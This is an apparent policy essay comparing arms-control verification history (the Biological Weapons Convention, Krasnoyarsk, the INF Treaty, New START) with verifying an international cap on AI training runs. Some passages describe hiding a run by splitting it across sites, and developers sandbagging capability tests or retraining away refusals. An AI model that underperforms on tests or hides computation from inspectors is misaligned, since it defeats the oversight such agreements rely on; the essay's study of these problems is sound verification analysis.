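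By 2025 and 2026, researchers were training models with tens of billions of weights on computers connected through the ordinary internet. The public examples used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and infrequent exchanges can make training less efficient, so a threshold run across 70 small sites remains unproven. Large companies already train across a few big data centres linked by dedicated fibre. A state with good engineers could probably manage something in between, and would accept some inefficiency to stay hidden.

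Slowing the run down reduces the signal further. With a tenth as many chips, the 70 sites would each have about 143 chips and draw 200 kW, but the run would take 290 days. The largest models might not fit in the memory of so few chips. A nuclear explosion can't be slowed or split up this way, because its chain reaction has to happen in one place and all at once. Muffling an explosion also seems to reach its physical limit at about 70-fold, while the limits on splitting a training run come from engineering and are likely to loosen.

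Splitting a run does make it more likely that some part of it will be discovered. If each of the 70 sites had an independent 2% chance of discovery during the month, the chance of finding at least one would be about 76%. But that site would have done only 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the threshold, and its owner could call it a small lawful project. Daley, in War on the Rocks, therefore treats a hidden cluster as a detection problem, but a run divided among firms or countries as a problem of accounting and attribution. Inspectors would need logs or copies of the updates to connect the sites to one model.

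Scher and Thiergart expect covert, widely distributed training to become more attractive once an agreement bans large runs, and think monitors may have to cover fairly small data centres, perhaps with 5,000 chips. They would rather track the chips and their supply chain than rely on finding secret sites. Tracking chips is also more likely to work in the running case, because splitting a run changes only how each site looks from outside. The state still needs at least 2.9 million chip-days on the slower chips, and every chip it uses has to come from a factory.

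## What happened to the ban that had no verification?

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germs as weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It was the first treaty in which many countries gave up a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, but it has never had inspectors. Germs growing in a flask are as hard to monitor from a distance as an AI training run, because they give off no signal that a sensor abroad could detect.

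### A ban by purpose

Members promise never to develop, make, store or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in types or quantities not justified by peaceful purposes, such as producing vaccines. They also give up any weapon or equipment designed to spread them. The Chemical Weapons Convention later adopted the same purpose-based test, known as the general-purpose criterion. A member that had stocks when the treaty took effect had nine months to destroy them or convert them to peaceful use, but nobody had the right to observe the destruction or conversion.

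A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The Council may investigate, and treaty members must cooperate if it does. But any of the Council's five permanent members, including Russia and formerly the Soviet Union, can veto an investigation. No member lodged a formal complaint until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation.

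In 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons because talks that also covered chemical weapons were stuck, largely over inspections. In November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. His advisers considered them slow and unpredictable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A treaty that bound other countries to do the same looked worth having even if nobody could verify compliance. The Soviet Union opposed inspections, and the negotiators even dropped a British proposal to let the UN Secretary-General investigate reports of biological weapons use.

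Inspectors would also have had little to count, because a laboratory could destroy its stock before an inspection, keep one vial and grow the rest back within days. With unlimited food, a bacterium that divides every 30 minutes has 2⁴⁸ descendants after a day, or about 280 trillion, which weigh about 280 grams at roughly a trillionth of a gram each. Material accountancy works for plutonium because plutonium doesn't multiply.

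### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union violated the treaty while serving as one of its three depositaries, the governments that look after its official documents. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes Biopreparat, an organisation that ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people, a figure that probably includes military laboratories outside it. The programme produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for use on intercontinental missiles. Biopreparat's official business was civilian medicine, which gave it an innocent explanation for its fermenters.

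In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1980 the United States, which suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, asked for an explanation under the treaty, but the Soviet government repeated its story. The KGB had taken the hospital records. When Soviet doctors presented the meat story in the United States in 1988, several American scientists found it plausible. Many already doubted a separate American charge, about "yellow rain" in South-East Asia.

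A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until 1992. The researchers interviewed victims' families and mapped where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory, and livestock had died further along the same line, a pattern that contaminated meat would not have produced. The team calculated that less than a gram of spores could have caused all the deaths.

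Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and gave Western governments their first detailed account of the programme. A second senior scientist, Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992. If the programme employed even 25,000 people on average, they worked about 400,000 person-years before the first senior defector left. This suggests, as does the case of Iraq's nuclear programme, that a large staff doesn't guarantee an informant.

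Boris Yeltsin, who had been Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted in 1992 that military work had caused it. In September that year, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's biological sites. Visits to civilian sites took place in 1993 and 1994, including Russian visits to Pfizer plants in the United States. But the governments couldn't agree on rules for military sites, and the visits stopped. American and British teams never got into Russia's main military laboratories, so they couldn't confirm that the programme had ended, even though defectors had told them where to look.

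### The protocol that failed

In 1991 the treaty's members asked a group of experts whether verification was technically possible. In 1992 and 1993 the group studied 21 measures, including surveys of scientific publications, satellite pictures, inspections and permanent monitoring. It concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could be useful. Governments began negotiating a binding protocol in 1995. By 2001 the chairman's draft provided for declarations of biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and factories, random visits to declared sites, and investigations of suspected violations.

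The United States rejected the draft verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said a country that cheated could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". According to Wasil and colleagues, Washington was also worried about proprietary information. Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, cites disputes over biodefence and export controls as well.

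American drug companies objected mainly to random visits. They could accept an investigation of a specific accusation, but feared that inspectors on random visits would learn how they made their products. Their risk was greater than a chemical company's because a few cells of a production strain can be enough to grow the strain, while a chemical sample may reveal only part of a recipe. Model weights carry the same risk, since a copy is enough to run the model.

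The United States objected that the protocol would detect too few violations and expose too much confidential information. Both objections can be true at once, because an inspector who can't tell a weapons fermenter from a vaccine fermenter learns a lot about the vaccine but gets little evidence of whether the site complies.

### Would the protocol have caught the Soviet Union?

The Soviet Union ran a very large illegal programme for years without other governments being able to prove it. Wasil and colleagues attribute this to the treaty's lack of robust verification, but the cases of non-compliance they describe in their comparison of five agreements only partly support that view. One of the five is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of states that coordinate their export controls.

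| Agreement | Main case of non-compliance | How others learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA safeguards | Iran's secret nuclear work | An Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002 |
| START treaties | Russia stopped New START inspections | Russia refused them openly |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Syria used chemical weapons after joining | International investigators found evidence |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Russia blocked updates to the control lists | Other members negotiated with it directly |
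| Biological Weapons Convention | The Soviet programme | Defectors revealed it |

Every agreement had a violator or an obstructive member, with or without inspections. But inspectors followed up the Iranian revelation and confirmed a breach, which nobody had the power to do in Sverdlovsk. The comparison is therefore better evidence that inspectors can confirm a suspected breach than that they uncover secret programmes on their own.

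Routine visits under the protocol might well have missed the Soviet programme. Moscow could have declared Biopreparat's institutes as vaccine producers, shown visitors the vaccines and left the worst sites off its list. A Pentagon project called Bacchus supports Mahley's objection. Between 1999 and 2000 it tested how easily someone could build a small germ factory from ordinary commercial equipment. The team built one in Nevada and made a harmless substitute for anthrax, apparently without its purchases raising an alarm.

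The chance to investigate the outbreak promptly is a much stronger argument for the protocol. Meselson's team could still reconstruct the path of the spores 13 years later from interviews, graves and weather records. Investigators who reached Sverdlovsk within weeks would also have had living patients and fresh samples. But the Soviet government would have had to let them in, and it had joined the treaty in the 1970s partly because it didn't have to accept inspections. If the treaty had required them, the Soviet Union might not have signed, and there would then have been no violation to find.

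### Reports and a working group

Since 1987, members have exchanged yearly reports on their laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The reports are due by 15 April, but a member that doesn't send one faces no penalty, and nobody has the authority to check the contents. The Soviet Union submitted reports while its biological weapons programme was still running. CBW Events (2025), a British service that covers the treaty's meetings, counted 117 reports for 2025 by that December, the sixth annual record in a row. That is a little over 60% of the 187 members Wasil and colleagues counted in 2024.

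Members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group on it and six other topics, including scientific advice and aid for peaceful biology. The group decides by consensus. It ended its December 2025 session with about half of its draft report agreed, according to CBW Events (2025). CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the share was 93.5% after the August 2026 session, counting text that delegates had accepted only informally.

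That percentage makes the talks look closer to success than they are. Under the usual diplomatic rules, no state has to stand by an agreed paragraph if the report as a whole fails. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions, and that the United States questioned the term "legally-binding" in the verification text. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies another serious dispute, over transfer controls. Some governments want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful work, while others insist on their right to refuse exports.

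The group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Session Program* (2026), and its report goes to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Even if the group fully succeeds, it won't create inspections. The draft discussed in December 2025 would have set up another group to develop verification measures, which might or might not be binding.

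China said in a November 2025 policy paper that it supports a binding protocol with effective verification. This is mildly encouraging for the running case, but China gives up little by supporting a protocol while no text is close to adoption.

### Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". The announcement surprised specialists because American governments had been wary of verification since 2001. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged the treaty's members to use the political opening instead of analysing the details.

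There were few details to analyse. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that Washington published no plan afterwards. On 15 December Thomas DiNanno, the official who later accused China of a nuclear test, spoke at an American side event in Geneva. He suggested using AI to help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. When he turned to verification in his last paragraph, he didn't mention AI. The United States submitted no working paper that month, and when the August 2026 session opened, the only paper submitted for it was from Iran.

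Software could make some of this work easier by comparing 117 reports with scientific papers and trade records and pointing out discrepancies. The treaty's support unit had three full-time staff in 2024, too few to do this thoroughly. But Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that AI can't create a verification regime that members haven't agreed to. Somebody would still need the right to visit a laboratory the software flagged. CBW Events (2025) doubts that governments would trust a system whose conclusions nobody can explain. If one government had built the system, its rivals would have even more reason to distrust it.

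### Missiles, fermenters and AI clusters

Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe use two properties to explain why some technologies are harder to control than others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how deeply the technology runs through the economy. Inspectors have to look closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and close inspection of a technology that is widely used in industry exposes secrets unrelated to weapons. Arms control is hardest when a technology has both problems.

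Daley uses their comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and distinctive. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain many commercial secrets. The bottom row of the table applies the same two tests to AI.

| Technology | Can an outsider tell what it is for? | How far does it run through the civilian economy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
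| Missile silos | Yes, often from a satellite | Hardly at all |
| Fermenters | Often not, even from inside the building | Food, drink, drugs and vaccines |
| Large AI clusters | Its size is visible, but its purpose isn't | Few owners, but customers in many industries |

Belfield makes a good case that AI is closer to missiles than to germ weapons. Writing in 2024, he expected that governments could focus on the 5 to 10 largest companies, each of which would do a leading training run only once or twice a year. If growth continued, he thought a run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. A germ factory that could kill thousands needs far fewer resources.

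The Soviet biological weapons programme, however, also had large institutes, a test site and tens of thousands of staff. Satellites could photograph its buildings, but nobody could prove from the pictures what went on inside. AI models, like germs, can be multiplied from a single copy. Customers throughout the economy use the same computing clusters as AI developers, so an inspector looking for one forbidden job would have to search through many lawful ones.

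Whether AI is more like the fermenters or the missiles depends mostly on what an agreement forbids. A ban on training models for cyberattacks would require inspectors to judge purpose, which would put AI close to the fermenters. In the running example, purpose doesn't matter, so inspectors only have to establish the size of a training run. This brings AI much closer to the missiles on distinguishability, but not on integration, because the logs still contain companies' secrets.

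Even the advantage of size may not last, because better training methods could let a few hundred chips produce a capability that now needs tens of thousands. A room with a few hundred chips is much more like a fermenter than a missile silo, so an agreement to control that capability would be easiest to verify in its first years.

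## How did verified treaties come apart?

Treaties with good verification have collapsed, often for reasons other than poor monitoring. In 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé asked what a government should do after it detects a violation. Roberts (2001) returned to his question. By then governments had gained many political, military and economic ways of dealing with violators, but Roberts thought the unresolved cases threatened the future of arms control as a whole.

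A violation can go uncorrected because nobody detects it, because governments disagree about what the evidence means, or because they agree but fail to respond effectively.

### Commissions for settling disputes

American and Soviet (later Russian) negotiators expected disputes, so they set up commissions to handle them. The 1972 agreements had the Standing Consultative Commission, the INF Treaty had the Special Verification Commission, and New START had the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Diplomats and technical experts from both sides met in private to exchange complaints and agree on procedures. The commissions had no judge, so they could reach a conclusion only if both governments accepted it.

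In 1979, Jimmy Carter's administration defended the first commission's record while asking the Senate to ratify SALT II. It said that for every activity the United States had complained about there, either the Soviet Union had stopped or later information had removed the concern. Richard Perle, a defence official under Ronald Reagan, argued that Carter's officials had merely accepted what the Soviets had already done. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, he called the commission "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" and said the real problem was violations.

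Perle was right that such a commission can't make a government admit what it is determined to deny. But private talks let a state correct a mistake without public embarrassment, and these successes attract little notice.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983, American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk that clearly broke the ABM Treaty's rule on early-warning radars. It was about 750 km from the nearest border and faced across some 4,000 km of Soviet territory. Cloud and long northern nights had delayed the discovery, and construction had already been under way for several years. Even so, the discovery came in time, because American analysts didn't expect the radar to operate until 1987.

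The evidence was also easy to interpret, but the Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space. In a December 1986 note, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty.

Two former Soviet arms control experts later wrote that the military chose the site for the Krasnoyarsk radar because it was cheaper than a lawful one in the far north, which would have had brutal weather and no infrastructure (Michael Krepon, *Krasnoyarsk*, Arms Control Wonk, 2019). American hardliners were right that the radar was a violation, but they also took it as evidence that Moscow was preparing to fight a nuclear war. If the two experts are right, the motive was to save money.

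The response took six years. The Pentagon wanted the United States to commit "offsetting violations", the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to settle old charges before any new agreement, and the State Department wanted clearer treaty language. In August 1988 the United States formally demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar, in a statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1988).

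Soviet negotiators argued that only the transmitter's antenna had to be removed, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reports that Moscow stopped construction that October and offered to turn the station into a space research centre. An ambassador told the Los Angeles Times that the dispute had become a matter of "face" for both governments (*Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*).

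Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic weapons, and Washington had made dismantling the radar a condition. In October 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reported that he implied the military had misled civilian leaders. But Katayev had known the truth nearly three years earlier.

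The delay did little military harm because the radar never operated, and crews could still tear it down. The United States also had something the Soviet leadership wanted.

### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying mycotoxins (poisons made by fungi) to its allies in South-East Asia. Refugees from Laos and Cambodia had described aircraft dropping a sticky yellow liquid, and the United States said attacks had killed more than 10,000 people. If the charge was true, the Soviet Union had helped to break the Biological Weapons Convention. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) examines the affair for its lessons about compliance.

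United Nations investigators reached no conclusion. Matthew Meselson and other scientists found that samples of the yellow material consisted largely of digested pollen. They concluded that it was the droppings of wild honeybees, which sometimes defecate in flight in large swarms. One American laboratory had reported toxins in a few samples, but others, including a US Army laboratory, tested many more and found none.

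Bee droppings explain the yellow spots very well, but they don't rule out attacks, because the refugees described several kinds of incident. The United States has never withdrawn the charge. It was doubtful whether a violation had been detected at all, because investigators couldn't reach the sites of the alleged attacks and relied on interviews and on samples that many people had handled.

### How the INF Treaty ended

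In July 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the INF Treaty prohibited. It didn't name the missile or describe its evidence, so Russia could reply that the charge was too vague to answer. American officials later identified the missile as the 9M729.

In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said that Russia had flown the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, and had then tested the same missile at shorter ranges from a mobile one. The treaty allowed fixed-launcher tests of missiles meant for ships or aircraft, so each set of tests could look lawful on its own. Only someone who knew that both sets used the same missile could recognise the violation.

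Russia denied that the 9M729 could fly 500 km and made its own charges, chiefly that American missile-defence sites in Europe used a type of launcher from which warships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Washington answered that the land-based version lacked the equipment to fire them. Inspectors might have helped settle both disputes, but INF inspections had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The Special Verification Commission met in 2016, for the first time in 13 years, and again in 2017, without result.

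In January 2019, Russia displayed a 9M729 launcher and canister to journalists and foreign military attachés near Moscow, and said that the missile's maximum range was 480 km. The United States and most of its allies stayed away, pointing out that nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at its canister. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later, the Pentagon tested a Tomahawk from a ground launcher of the type Russia had complained about. The test made Russia's complaint more plausible, but it didn't show that the European sites could launch Tomahawks.

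American intelligence seems to have detected the violation, and the NATO allies accepted its interpretation. The response failed because Washington had little to offer that Moscow valued more than the missile. Krepon speculates that Russian generals wanted to recover what Gorbachev had given up in 1987. He adds that withdrawal freed the Pentagon to build such missiles.

### Syria and the Security Council

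Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. The UN Security Council resolved to impose measures under its enforcement powers if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons again. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and international teams removed and destroyed them.

Investigators from the UN and the OPCW later found that Syrian government forces had used chlorine in 2014 and 2015, and sarin in April 2017. The resolution didn't make penalties automatic, so the Council had to vote on them. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. That autumn, Russia vetoed three proposals to extend the investigators' mandate.

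OPCW members got around the veto in 2018 by voting to let the organisation itself identify who was responsible for an attack. Its new team also blamed the Syrian air force, and in April 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for gassing civilians. The investigators had done their job in wartime, and the failure was almost entirely in the response to their findings.

### Treaties that ended without a violation

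Verification can reassure a government that its rival is complying with a treaty, but it can't make the government want to keep it. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, six months after George W. Bush gave notice. Moscow had corrected the Krasnoyarsk radar violation long before, but Bush wanted to build defences that the treaty didn't allow, against missiles from states such as North Korea. The United States also left the 2015 Iran deal without a major violation to cite, although it did complain of Russian restrictions when it left the Open Skies Treaty.

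New START broke down over six years. The two sides stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said Russia couldn't admit American inspectors while NATO countries were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*. The United States proposed an emergency session of the treaty's commission the next month, but Russia refused, so the commission could do nothing about the suspension.

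In response, the United States stopped sharing its own six-monthly data in March 2023 and its notifications in June. The State Department called these steps lawful countermeasures. They denied Russia the benefits of a system it had stopped supporting, but also left both countries with less information.

The formal American findings against Russia concern inspections, data, notifications and missed commission meetings. An ABC News report carried by the radio station WHEE says Washington never accused Russia of exceeding the numerical limits. However, the State Department did state a suspicion, short of a finding, that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. In its last exchange, in September 2022, Russia had declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, according to the Arms Control Association. The State Department judged that Russia's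 non-compliance did not threaten American security.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year, but without the inspections. Afterwards, there were reports of a six-month handshake deal to respect the limits. Lewis and Stein (2026) were sceptical in their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, because the two sides had no verification and no agreed definition of what the limits covered. The American navy, for example, had disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each missile submarine to meet the treaty's limits, and can apparently reverse the change.

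American officials denied that any such deal existed. In September, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers, but outsiders can't see extra warheads under a missile's nose cone.

### The talks in late 2026

In October 2026 Donald Trump said the United States was already discussing nuclear reductions with Russia and China, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. On 19 November he met Putin and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) of their declaration contains two sentences on nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no date for the dialogue, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented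 summit* (2026).

The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Trump had not ruled out mutual inspections of the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals as part of a future deal. The next day, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov told the news agency Interfax that there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the association's head, Daryl Kimball, also found no negotiations under way.

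The main obstacle is that Washington wants China in any new treaty. China has about 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 4,000 each, and Beijing refuses to negotiate reductions from that position. The running case would face this difficulty less, because it requires declarations but no cuts.

### Fewer new treaties with inspectors

In a database of 128 arms control agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, researchers counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. Wan, Tefera and colleagues add in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that nearly 40% of all the agreements have no oversight. They conclude that strict verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable, and that this opportunity ended after the 1990s.

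The decline is real, but the count of new treaties exaggerates it. By 2000, treaties already covered chemical weapons, nuclear tests and most long-range missiles, so there was less left to regulate. The count also leaves out the growth of older systems. Most of the 146 states with an Additional Protocol brought it into force after 2000. The category is also loosely defined, since it includes New START, whose inspectors worked for the parties rather than an independent body.

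The emphasis on trust is harder to accept, because Reagan's government was publicly accusing Moscow of cheating while it negotiated the INF Treaty. Each government wanted the other's missiles gone, which may matter more than trust.

### A dispute over a training run

Governments would have far less time to resolve disputes over AI. The table compares the timescales of three of the cases above with the 29 days that the campus of 100,000 slower chips needs for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

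| Dispute | Period | Length | Runs the campus could finish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krasnoyarsk | satellite discovery to Soviet admission | 6 years 3 months | about 79 |
| INF | public charge to end of treaty | 5 years | about 63 |
| Syria | first attack later blamed on the government to loss of voting rights | 7 years | about 88 |

Even a consultative commission's ordinary timetable would be too slow for AI. New START's commission had to meet at least twice a year. If it met only twice, at even intervals, a new complaint would wait three months on average, long enough for three runs on the slower chips or seven on the faster ones. An AI commission would need staff on duty every day and a deadline measured in hours for the first answer to a complaint.

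Suppose an informant tells American intelligence that a Chinese data centre has started an undeclared training run. Analysts take ten days to check the report, and officials take another week to decide whether they can use it. By then, the slower campus has 12 days left and the faster one finished five days ago. Beijing may identify the informant if Washington names the building and the starting date, but without details it can dismiss the charge, as Moscow did in 2014. The annual inspection quota suggested earlier would let Washington send a team without explaining why it chose that site.

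The inspectors may then find a building full of busy chips and an operator who says they are serving customers. The Krasnoyarsk radar was easier to judge because the treaty specified where a radar could stand and which way it could face. The closest equivalent for AI would be the rule suggested earlier, that a large undeclared cluster is itself a violation. That rule wouldn't help with a disguised training run at a declared site, where the parties would have to argue about logs, much as they argued about the 9M729's test flights.

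The parties would also need to agree in advance on penalties that take effect without a further vote. These penalties should increase the flow of information. If a host missed the deadline for producing its logs, for example, the other state could gain ten extra inspections that year. The injured state could instead withhold its own declarations, as the United States did in 2023. That is quick and easy to reverse, but the agreement in the running case provides only information, so a few rounds of retaliation would leave nothing of it.

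The host might refuse those too and suspend the agreement, as Russia suspended New START. The two governments should therefore set up the commission under a separate agreement, so that it can keep meeting when declarations stop. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is already separate from any AI treaty, and they could use it to raise the first complaint.

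## What can software do that weapons cannot, and which designs answer it?

Even a commission that met every day would have to judge a kind of evidence that no earlier treaty dealt with, because a trained model is a file rather than a physical object like a missile, a nerve agent or plutonium. Several verification methods that worked for physical objects fail for files.

### Copies leave no gap in the accounts

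Material accountancy works because plutonium that leaves a store is then missing from it. If an employee copies a model's weights, the original stays where it was, so an inventory would show nothing missing. The trillion-weight model in the earlier examples takes up one terabyte at one byte per weight, which a connection of 10 billion bits a second can send in about 13 minutes.

Inspectors can recognise an exact copy once they have found it, because identical files have the same digital fingerprint. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and no fingerprint can show that other copies don't exist. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues describe this as an uneven burden of proof. A state can prove it has something by showing it, but needs a great deal of evidence to prove it has nothing else. They consider it extremely difficult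 to show that nobody has copied a set of data.

The INF Treaty relied mainly on destroying weapons in front of inspectors. This method doesn't work for software, because destroying one copy doesn't show that no others exist. Copying also means that controls on production don't stop a finished model from spreading. Harack and colleagues put the cost of creating the largest models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Once a developer has published a large model's weights, other people can make small changes to it and run it on a small scale for thousands of dollars.

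Anyone who steals a model needs chips to run it, but not many. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a trillion weights. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would allow groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, which is too few to train a leading model but enough to run a stolen one. Running a million copies would take a large data centre, so controlling chips would still limit mass use.

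In the running example, copying a model isn't a violation, because the parties promise only to declare training runs. But copying complicates the rule suggested earlier, which counts all the computation that goes into a model as one run. Suppose an American company publishes a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a Chinese company improves it with another 3 × 10²⁵. The model has now used 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although neither company's own training exceeded the threshold. The rule would also require a student who slightly adjusts a very large published model to file a declaration. The agreement could count the original model's compute only when the new training uses at least a tenth of the threshold, and keep a running total for each country to catch a series of smaller steps.

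### A model can change after it passes

Once inspectors confirm that a missile is of a permitted type, they can tag it and recognise it a year later, but a developer can retrain a model overnight. Another 10²² FLOP of training, one ten-thousandth of the threshold, takes about seven hours on 1,000 of the slower chips and might add a skill or remove a trained refusal. The developer can also connect the model to new tools without changing its weights.

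A developer can change a model after it passes inspection, so certifying it once is not enough. Honest developers also change their models often. If every update required a new test, a company that updates a model every two weeks would need 26 tests a year for that model alone, nearly all of them prompted by innocent changes.

Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's data hidden from the other. If developers used such an environment both for tests and for serving customers, inspectors could confirm that the weights in use were the ones they had tested. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions soon but doubt that existing chips could resist attacks by a capable state. The method also wouldn't reveal a new tool that the developer had attached from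 outside.

### No instrument measures a dangerous ability

Plutonium emits neutrons that can be measured, and its owner cannot stop it from doing so. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements of this kind, which trained experts can check for themselves against objective standards. They see no equivalent for AI that would detect a harmful outcome in advance. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to try to learn how it produces its answers, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods don't yet yield evidence that the whole field would accept.

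Inspectors therefore have to test the model by giving it tasks. A success shows that the model can do a task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. Suppose a model fails at a dangerous task 300 times. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, testers could be 95% confident that this chance is below 1%, by the same arithmetic as for a sample of 300 chips. But at a 1% chance, a user who tried 1,000 times could still expect ten successes.

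A developer can also deliberately make a model do badly on tests, which is known as sandbagging. Harack and colleagues list this among the open problems of model testing, along with systems that combine several models, and with distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. Testing each model separately could miss what a combination can do.

Developers can train a model to pass any test they know about, so Harack and colleagues advise states to keep part of their tests secret. But the state hosting the test then has to run a rival's secret program on its most valuable file. Harack and colleagues propose checking that the program does only what its owner claims, using further tests called meta-evaluations, but concede that these may never be perfect.

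Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors can prove that a model scored below an agreed limit, somebody still has to show that the limit addresses the danger. Better security can't solve this separate problem. The running case avoids it by regulating the size of a run, but it then relies on a proxy that gradually weakens as algorithms improve.

### Companies decide what to publish

Two experts quoted in War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) say that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a general-purpose capability. The article still compares the American president's sole power to order a nuclear launch with the power of AI company heads to release a model that others may misuse. The comparison is fair as a warning about concentrated responsibility.

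The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members to give nuclear weapons to anyone else, and they can keep that promise because they own the weapons. A similar promise about AI models would mean little if private companies could lawfully post their models' weights for anyone to download. Once the weights are posted, no government can recall them. An AI agreement would therefore need national laws requiring companies to give notice before they publish the weights of any model above the threshold.

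Scher and Thiergart mostly set this problem aside by assuming that governments will be involved in major future AI projects. They may be right, but an agreement reached before governments are involved would need those laws first.

### What the main proposals borrow

The main proposals all rely on monitoring chips or the supplies needed to make them, because these are the parts of AI development that inspectors can find and touch. They differ on what would work before the technology is ready.

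| Proposal | Borrows | Assumes | Leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baker and colleagues | informants and national intelligence | devices can be made to resist a hostile state | how to build those devices |
| Harack and colleagues | declarations and joint inspection of equipment | both states can trust one neutral data centre | AI in weapons and other mobile devices |
| Scher and Thiergart | inspectors, cameras and gate monitoring | strong political will | reliable tests of ability |
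| Scher and colleagues | declared sites and challenge inspections | Washington and Beijing both want a halt | how to detect forbidden research |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | the test-ban network and the chemical inspectorate | a treaty with many members exists | what counts as an anomaly |

Aaron Scher is an author of three of the five proposals and Miles Brundage is an author of two, so agreement among the proposals is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no authors in common.

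### Checking a computation without seeing it

Harack and colleagues designed their system to work under difficult assumptions: that developers will be able to divide training among many sites with little loss, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work. A system that works under all these assumptions should also work if some of them prove false.

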